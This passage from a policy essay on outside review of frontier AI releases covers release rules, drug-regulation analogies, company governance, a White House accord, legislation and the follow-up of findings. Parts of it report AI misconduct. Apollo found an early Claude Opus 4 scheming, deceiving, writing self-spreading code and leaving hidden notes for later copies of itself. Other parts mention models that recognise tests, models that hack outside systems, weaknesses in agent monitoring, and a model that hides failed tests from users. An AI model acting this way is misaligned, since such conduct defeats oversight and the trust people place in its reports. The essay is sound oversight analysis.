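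The default rule also affects how developers and reviewers behave before launch. If the release goes ahead when the reviewer is silent, the developer gains by giving access late and answering questions slowly. If the release has to wait, the developer wants the reviewer to start early and have everything they need, but the reviewer has little reason to hurry. A waiting rule therefore needs a time limit, which should start only when the reviewer has received the agreed access. None of these rules covers a model the company already uses internally.

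### How medicine handles the same problem

American drug law has used all three defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA examiner, thought the safety data were poor. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had let the period run out, the company could have started selling the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects.

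Until 1962, companies could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. Congress then required them to wait for approval. The FDA now aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six for urgent ones. The first trials in people still follow the older rule and may begin 30 days after an application unless the FDA stops them. Those trials involve few people under close supervision, so a mistake does less damage than it would after the drug goes on sale.

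Recall is the last resort, and it can come years after a product's release. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after its approval, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

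Clinical trials also provide a closer model for AI reviewers, the data and safety monitoring board. The company running a large trial chooses and pays a small group of outside doctors and statisticians to serve on the board. They see the results for each treatment as they come in, while the company's managers normally do not. A written charter, agreed before the trial starts, sets out how often the board meets and, in many cases, what results would justify stopping. The board can only recommend stopping the trial.

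In late 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients. It had spent about $800 million on the drug. On 30 November its chief executive told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later the monitoring board reported that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the control group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug the same day.

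The sponsor's payment did not prevent that recommendation, which is encouraging for reviewers paid by AI developers. But a company that ignored its monitoring board would have to explain itself to the FDA and the ethics committees that approved the trial, either of which could halt the trial, and later perhaps to a court. The board's advice has force because these bodies can act if the company ignores it. Most AI reviewers have a similar relationship with the company, but no comparable bodies to act when their advice is ignored.

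AI developers could still copy the charter. A developer and a reviewer could agree in advance that a launch will wait if, for example, testers find a new universal jailbreak within 40 hours of testing the final safeguards. Some dangers won't fit such a rule, because signs of deception in a model are harder to count than deaths in a trial. For dangers that do fit, agreeing on the threshold early prevents an argument in the last week before launch.

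### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Of the company bodies with a say over releases, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most explicit power. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it an independent board committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The board also gave it the power to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, but at that stage the board could have revoked this power.

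The power became more secure in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court. In return for their consent, OpenAI agreed to several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and can require safeguards up to and including halting a release.
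- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

Two attorneys general can now hold OpenAI to these terms, which makes the terms much stronger than an ordinary company policy. The attorneys general did not gain a right to approve models, however. The committee is still a group of directors, and when the agreements took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

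Transluce can report directly to this committee, which is the clearest documented way for an outsider's finding to reach a body that can halt a release. But nothing published ties Transluce's report to a launch date or requires the committee to respond, so OpenAI could release a model before the committee has finished reading the report.

Outsiders also can't tell how willingly the committee uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. The committee's influence also depends on what managers tell it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee would depend less on those executives if every outside reviewer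 had the right to brief it.

### Anthropic's trust and its rewritten policy

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more indirectly. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board, eventually a majority. They have no published power to halt a particular model. If they thought the company reckless, they could choose different directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. That might matter a lot over several years, but it would hardly help a reviewer with 14 days. Large enough majorities of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

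The trustees receive Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain why it considers continued development and release acceptable. Independent outsiders may review these reports, so a reviewer's criticism could well reach the trustees. Anthropic's public description includes no right for reviewers to contact the trustees directly and no requirement to finish a review before a launch. Anthropic could easily add a right of contact, since it already shares the reports with both the trustees and the reviewers.

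For more than two years, Anthropic had a stronger rule. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 with a promise to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards then available. A reviewer who showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards could have cited that promise as a reason to stop.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its general promise to pause on its own, partly because it thought that if a careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and adds the regular risk reports. Outsiders can now learn more about the company's reasoning, but a finding against a model is less likely to stop its release.

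Anthropic may be right that a pause would achieve little if other developers ignored it. Still, the episode shows that a company's promise gives outsiders little power. Anthropic made the rule, judged whether it applied, and could rewrite it when it became more difficult to keep. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw the committee's power, because it promised two attorneys general that the committee would have it.

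### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
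2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer lets the auditor report to directors who are supposed to be independent of management, which many evaluators have been unable to do. But none of the layers makes a release depend on what an auditor finds. If an auditor discovers a week before launch that a monitor misses half of what it should catch, the committee has to make sure the company fixes the monitor, but the company can launch before fixing it.

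Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

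The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. A firm could even audit controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but she is right that the accord has this gap.

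The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House task force that oversees it started work in October by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by then, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and their board committees are to meet to review compliance.

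According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet these commitments, and the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date. No one has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must cover. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in mid-January and hold its first committee meeting two weeks later without breaking its commitments.

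The accord could still lead to a delay if a board committee treated an auditor's warning as a reason to wait. The company could make this likely by giving the committee written power to halt releases, as OpenAI has done, and by scheduling the audit before the next big launch. Otherwise, the auditor can only try to persuade the company to wait.

### The American government has already stopped a model

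On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two already released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect at once and also covered foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order completely on 30 June. OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

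These details come from a letter by five Democratic senators, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). According to the letter, the administration at first did not disclose its security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. A test result can therefore stop a frontier model very quickly if it reaches an official with the power to act on it.

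But the case is a poor model for review. Users had no warning, and Anthropic negotiated with the department in private for 18 days. The senators had to ask afterwards which standards applied, how a company could present its own evidence and whether it could appeal. Outside reviewers had no defined part in the process, which the senators also asked about.

### What the law allows

The laws and bills below are the main ones that deal directly with releases by frontier developers.

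| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine | Could an outside reviewer's finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the European Commission acts on it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
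| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | $10 million per violation per day | Only if the Commerce Secretary acts on it |
| Secure AI Act (federal) | Bill | At least $100,000 a day for refusing access | No |

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model, including through its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces the fines in the table.

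Outside experts can also formally start this process. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A contracted evaluator isn't part of this panel but could pass a worrying result to a member if its contract allowed it, which is another reason to negotiate an exception for urgent dangers.

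The AI Act does not make a developer wait for approval, so in the example the model could launch on day 14. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers of the most capable models undertake to have independent external evaluators test them. They can skip this testing if they show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also send the AI Office a safety report by the time of launch, including any reports the evaluators produced. The Commission may therefore learn of an adverse finding just as the model goes on sale. It has had the power to fine for only four months, so nobody knows how quickly it would act.

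California and New York both considered stronger laws than the ones they passed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm and let the state's attorney general sue to prevent such a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

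Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how far outsiders helped assess each new model. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The RAISE Act will require similar documents and allow 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under these laws, a reviewer's finding can embarrass a company, and could lead to a fine if the company broke its own published rules by releasing the model, but a company can write a framework that leaves it free to release.

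In September 2026, the lawmakers behind these two acts and a similar Illinois law called on the leading companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with independent verification, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require yearly independent audits of large developers, and the largest, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. Its most unusual provision, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days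 and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The company would get a fast hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case.

A licensed verifier would have to refer a danger of this kind to the government within 72 hours. If the verifier found one on day 10 of the example, the Secretary would have to be told by day 13 and could halt the launch on day 14, but would not have to. This process applies only to catastrophic risks, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A verifier that found a model could help thieves steal $100 million could not use it to seek a suspension.

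The Canary Institute identifies other weaknesses in the bill. The official in charge would have no guaranteed budget, no fixed term and no power to demand documents. The Secretary could also suspend smaller developers' models, but those developers would not need a licensed verifier, and nobody would have to pass their incident reports on to the Secretary. The bill would also displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. It lacks the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft.

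Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the company could release the model before the agency finished testing, and could ignore its guidance. If access began today, the launch in the example would move from day 14 to day 21, still nine days before the review ends. A fine of $100,000 a day for refusing access would total $36.5 million over a year, which is small beside the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September.

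None of this was law in early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. On 29 September, the day of the accord, opponents blocked another bill on reviewing models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a separate safety bill, which insiders considered the only one with a chance before 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell has also published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

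### Should anyone outside the company have a veto?

In response to Trump's voluntary testing order, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the government must be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (quoted in CGTN, 2026). Opponents of such a power make four main arguments, each with some merit.

Delaying a model that helps doctors or finds software flaws harms the people who would have benefited from it, and they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines reaching Americans by more than half, though other researchers doubt that the law caused all of the fall. The delays under discussion for AI are usually weeks, whereas a new drug can take years. A developer can avoid most of the delay by bringing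 in the reviewer earlier. If a review takes 30 days and starts on a late checkpoint 25 days before the planned launch, the launch slips by five days.

Safety tests may also be too unreliable to justify stopping a release. In the earlier example, if the reviewer also raised a false alarm about 5% of sound models, it would correctly stop 16 models out of 100 and wrongly stop four. But if only two models in 100 had a serious fault, about three-quarters of the stops would be mistakes. Reviewers also miss dangers when models recognise a test, so a veto could give the public false confidence in the models that pass. These are good reasons to keep a stop short and have a second team check the finding quickly, but not to let the developer decide alone, because it relies on much the same tests and has more to gain from a favourable reading.

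The argument about foreign rivals became more concrete after the June suspension. In their letter, the senators note that the share price of a Chinese AI company roughly doubled afterwards, and warn that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones. The concern is reasonable, though a share price is weak evidence of lost customers. But their main complaint was about secrecy and surprise, and they want Congress to create a predictable system by law. Unlike the June order, a delay before launch would not cut off existing customers. The company could also keep training its next model, so a wait of two or three weeks should reduce any technical lead only slightly.

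A veto can't do much about a dangerous foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The EU can restrict foreign developers' models in its own market, but not the copies already on people's computers. This weakens the case for a veto over abilities that foreign models already have, but it matters less for a dangerous new ability that only the most advanced developer could release.

The last objection is that a veto would protect large companies from competition. OpenAI can afford a legal department and several audits at once, but a start-up with one product could run out of money while it waits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, which a sceptic might take as a sign that the rules would suit the company. The bill's size thresholds are meant to address this objection. Yearly audits would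 apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending, and continuous verification only to those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. This protects most start-ups, but a small company that built something dangerous cheaply would also escape an audit.

The June order also raises the worry that officials could use a veto to punish a company they dislike. The administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic when it suspended the company's models. No evidence shows that the dispute influenced the order, but outsiders could not rule it out because the standard was secret. The FRONTIER Act would make such abuse harder by requiring a written finding, a fast hearing and an expiry date. A published finding from an independent reviewer would also help, because a court could then compare the official's reasons with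 the evidence.

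## Whether developers act on what reviewers find

Few outsiders can make a frontier developer delay a release, so an adverse finding usually changes something only if the developer chooses to act on it. Developers have sometimes fixed faults within days of hearing about them. But most of what is known about those fixes comes from the companies, which are more likely to describe faults they have fixed than ones they have left alone.

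### The Belfer Center's count

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure the whole field. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on them. Harvard's Belfer Center published the results on 18 November 2026, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

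The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings (86.0%).

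Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. This is unsurprising because most of the legal powers to turn a finding into an order are very new or exist only in bills.

### How to read the 86%

The figure includes faults that companies fixed without saying so, so it is not the share of findings they ignored. A company may have good reasons to keep a fix private, since describing a repaired filter can show attackers where to look for similar holes. It may also retrain a model for several reasons at once without recording which outside finding prompted which change. The repairs that followed the British and American institutes' safeguard tests in 2025 are public only because Anthropic and OpenAI decided to write about them.

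But private fixes would have to be very common for the result to be reassuring. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, 77 of the 179 significant findings (43%) would still be unaddressed. To bring that share below 10%, companies would have to have privately fixed at least 137 of the 154 (about 89%).

Some errors could make the companies look better than they deserve. A documented fix counts even if nobody outside the company has checked that it works. For example, AISI never got to properly test OpenAI's final fixes to GPT-5.5. The 449 reports also exclude anything a developer kept an evaluator from publishing.

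The count also depends on judgments about which hazards are credible, which risks are significant and which responses are proportionate. Defining the criteria for significant risk beforehand made it harder to adjust them to suit the results. Using the developers' own frameworks was also sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard it has itself described as serious. But those frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so the count is probably a poor guide to how developers respond to findings about other harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal user. Casper was also the lead author of a 2024 paper arguing that auditors need more than black-box access. A second team with different views should recode a sample of the findings, though the earlier paper is no reason to reject the numbers.

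Developers had less than three weeks to answer the study before early December. In its guide to outside evaluations, published six months before the study, OpenAI argued that a test must be designed to validly assess a frontier model, and noted that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Developers might make the same argument in reply to the study. Some of the 154 findings may well come from weak tests, and no company should change its model because of a mistaken result, but it could still explain publicly why the result is mistaken. Such an explanation would not count as a response in the study, which includes only mitigations, but readers would learn much more from it than from silence.

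Evaluators could find out fairly easily how common private fixes are by retesting a random sample of the weaknesses, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If they retested 30 of the 154 weaknesses on the companies' current models and found that 15 had disappeared, they could conclude with reasonable confidence that between a third and two-thirds of all 154 had disappeared. Until someone does this, the Belfer Center study is strong evidence that the public can't tell what happened to most serious findings, but weaker evidence that companies neglected them. The study's own conclusion refers to "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently.

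### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo put the model in situations where deceiving people would help it pursue a goal, and found that it schemed and deceived more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice.

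Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and reported the advice in its system card. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions. They thought the main problem was that the model followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because they had accidentally left out a set of training examples. After further training, Anthropic considered the problem largely solved, based on its own tests. It did not publish a retest by Apollo of the final version.

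It is hard to say how much difference the advice made, since Anthropic already knew about the behaviour and would have kept training an unfinished model anyway. But the advice came when it was still easy to follow. A similar warning about the final version, a week before launch, would have forced Anthropic to choose between acting on it and keeping the launch date. For some dangers, even testing well before release may be too late. Apollo Research argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

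Companies have also changed their internal monitoring after outsiders examined it. In February and March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after another outside test in 2026 found gaps in it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

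It is harder to tell whether a company has fixed a problem when the reviewer objects to its reasoning than when the reviewer finds a hole in a filter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. One was that AI models might automate research and development, speeding up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or let dangerous AI systems cause disasters. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", but it qualified each of its other three ratings, with wording such as "very low but not negligible".

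METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support that rating. Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests had stopped being informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR had several objections:

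- The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, which may have put some pressure on them to lower their estimates, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
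- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. A heading in it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation. But if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

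The last objection is particularly awkward for Anthropic because its safety policy also treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a danger threshold. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 came after the company had built much stronger models than Opus 4.6. It therefore isn't evidence that the February rating was wrong, but it shows why the argument needed to cover acceleration.

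METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a scientific field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. A company could read agreement with its conclusion as permission to leave its argument unchanged.

METR published the review on 8 May in two versions (METR, 2026). In the original, METR judged Anthropic's report as it had received it, and in the updated version it allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR had done the same in March when it reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, after Anthropic sent it a revised copy (METR, 2026). Readers can compare the two versions to see which objections the company had agreed to deal with.

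METR said it expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the automated research section. Anthropic would make clear that one participant had never directly answered the question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate, and METR had classed the error about the missing answer as significant. But the updated review still contains METR's other significant objections, to the coarse answer choices, the reliance on employees' estimates and the neglect of acceleration. As of 26 May, the update log on Anthropic's (2026) policy page, where Anthropic had announced the sabotage report in February, did not mention a revised Risk Report.

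METR also recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an option for a chance below 1% or let participants enter any percentage. It suggested that Anthropic report measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research or the efficiency of its algorithms. Anthropic could adopt all of these recommendations without delaying a model's release or revealing a secret.

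The process was also slow. METR's official review of one section began on 6 March and took nine weeks to publish. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered. If a company treats a review as closed when it replaces the model, it can leave criticism of its methods unaddressed and repeat the same survey next time.

Anthropic's rules give reviewers some help with this. On 29 April, two days after METR sent Anthropic both versions, the company authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The timing alone does not show that METR's criticism prompted the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not requested a review of the next report, from August.

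Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report and to recommend ways of reducing the risks. The policy does not require Anthropic to answer. Each risk report must discuss changes in safeguards and missed safety goals since the last one, so Anthropic could easily add a section on what it did about each recommendation. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures, which would cover answers to reviewers if those were one of the procedures.

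### How other industries follow up

The Belfer study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently if their industry, like those, had formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and, like most AI evaluators, cannot order anyone to fix anything. But when it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law give a formal written answer within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, and must give reasons for a refusal. This duty does not apply to aircraft makers or airlines. The board publishes the status of its recommendations and labels answers it finds unacceptable. It says recipients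 have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 14% in the Belfer study, because the board can follow a recommendation for years and knows what the recipients did.

A drug factory usually has 15 working days to answer an FDA inspector's list of problems if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency publishes warning letters, and it issues a close-out letter only after checking that the company has corrected the problems. A nuclear power station operator that receives a notice of violation normally has to explain what caused the violation, what it has done in response, and when it will fully comply.

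Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the board that inspects American audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm has not satisfied the board by then. An AI developer might accept a similar rule more readily than immediate publication, because it could keep an embarrassing weakness private by fixing it. But 12 months would be far too long for AI, since a developer may release several models in that time.

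Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, uses a much shorter period. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Makers took about 80 days on average in 2018 and 52 days in 2021, when only one flaw exceeded the deadline and its short grace period. Software companies were also improving their security for other reasons, so the deadline does not explain all of the improvement. But Project Zero has no legal power over the makers, so its record suggests that a deadline and a credible promise to publish can have some effect without legal power.

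### A follow-up procedure for AI developers

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) outlines a procedure for licensed private verifiers. The company documents what it did about a finding and why, and sends this to the verifier and the public body that oversees the verifier. The verifier then retests the system and checks whether the correction has caused related faults. The company and the public body see the full record, including confidential material.

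No such public body oversees most AI evaluators. A developer and a reviewer could still write most of this into their contract and send the full record to an independent committee of the developer's board. Four clauses would be enough to start.

Developers should have to respond to reviewers' findings in writing within a fixed time. Thirty days seems reasonable for most findings, and three days for a danger that could cause serious harm immediately. If the model is not yet public, the developer should respond before the launch. It should have to say whether it will fix the fault, fix part of it, accept the risk or dispute the finding, and give its reasons.

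One named person should be responsible for each finding and have the authority to change the product or process at fault. The head of a safety team may not be the right choice if a product manager can overrule them.

The reviewer should do a retest on the version that people will use. The original contract should guarantee the access and money for this, so that the retest doesn't depend on a new invitation. Repeating the old attack a few times isn't enough, because by the 3/n bound even 30 failed attempts in a row are consistent with a success rate of almost 10%. The reviewer also needs time to invent new attacks.

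**A public record of what remains open.** The record should list every significant finding until the reviewer agrees to close it. Here is how part of one might look 90 days after a review, with invented entries:

| Finding | Developer's response | Owner | Retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses requests written in a cipher | Fixed on day 12 | Head of safeguards | No success in 300 attempts | Closed |
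| Monitoring misses a third of internal agents | Full coverage promised by day 120 | Head of security | Due on day 130 | Open |
| Staff survey is too coarse to show that a risk is "very low" | Disputed, with published reasons | Chief scientist | Not applicable | Open, disputed |
| Model hides failed tests from users during long coding tasks | Risk accepted until the next version | Head of product | Due before the next release | Open |

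A developer may object that such a list would show attackers where to aim. To reduce that risk, entries can name the type of weakness without describing the method, and the reviewer can hold back especially dangerous entries for a fixed period. Entries about weaknesses in a company's monitoring of its own agents, for example, may need to stay vague for longer, because a future model could learn about those weaknesses from its training data. The list can still show how many such findings are unresolved and how old they are.

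Companies with thousands of employees can handle the work of answering these letters, though they might also complain about it. The Belfer researchers counted 179 significant findings in 42 months, or about four a month across all developers. The number would rise if embedded evaluators began to report regularly, but those evaluators would also be on hand to discuss the findings.

A company could also game the procedure by promising a repair and then doing very little, so the record should describe the repair as well as its status. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly notes that details in evaluators' public reports help readers judge whether a company's proposed actions are adequate, although detailed reports take more work and are more likely to expose vulnerabilities.

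Open findings should carry over when the developer replaces a model, unless a retest shows that the new one doesn't have the fault. Under that rule, METR's objections to the February survey would have stayed open when Anthropic moved on to Mythos Preview, and the company would have had to answer them before using the same survey again.
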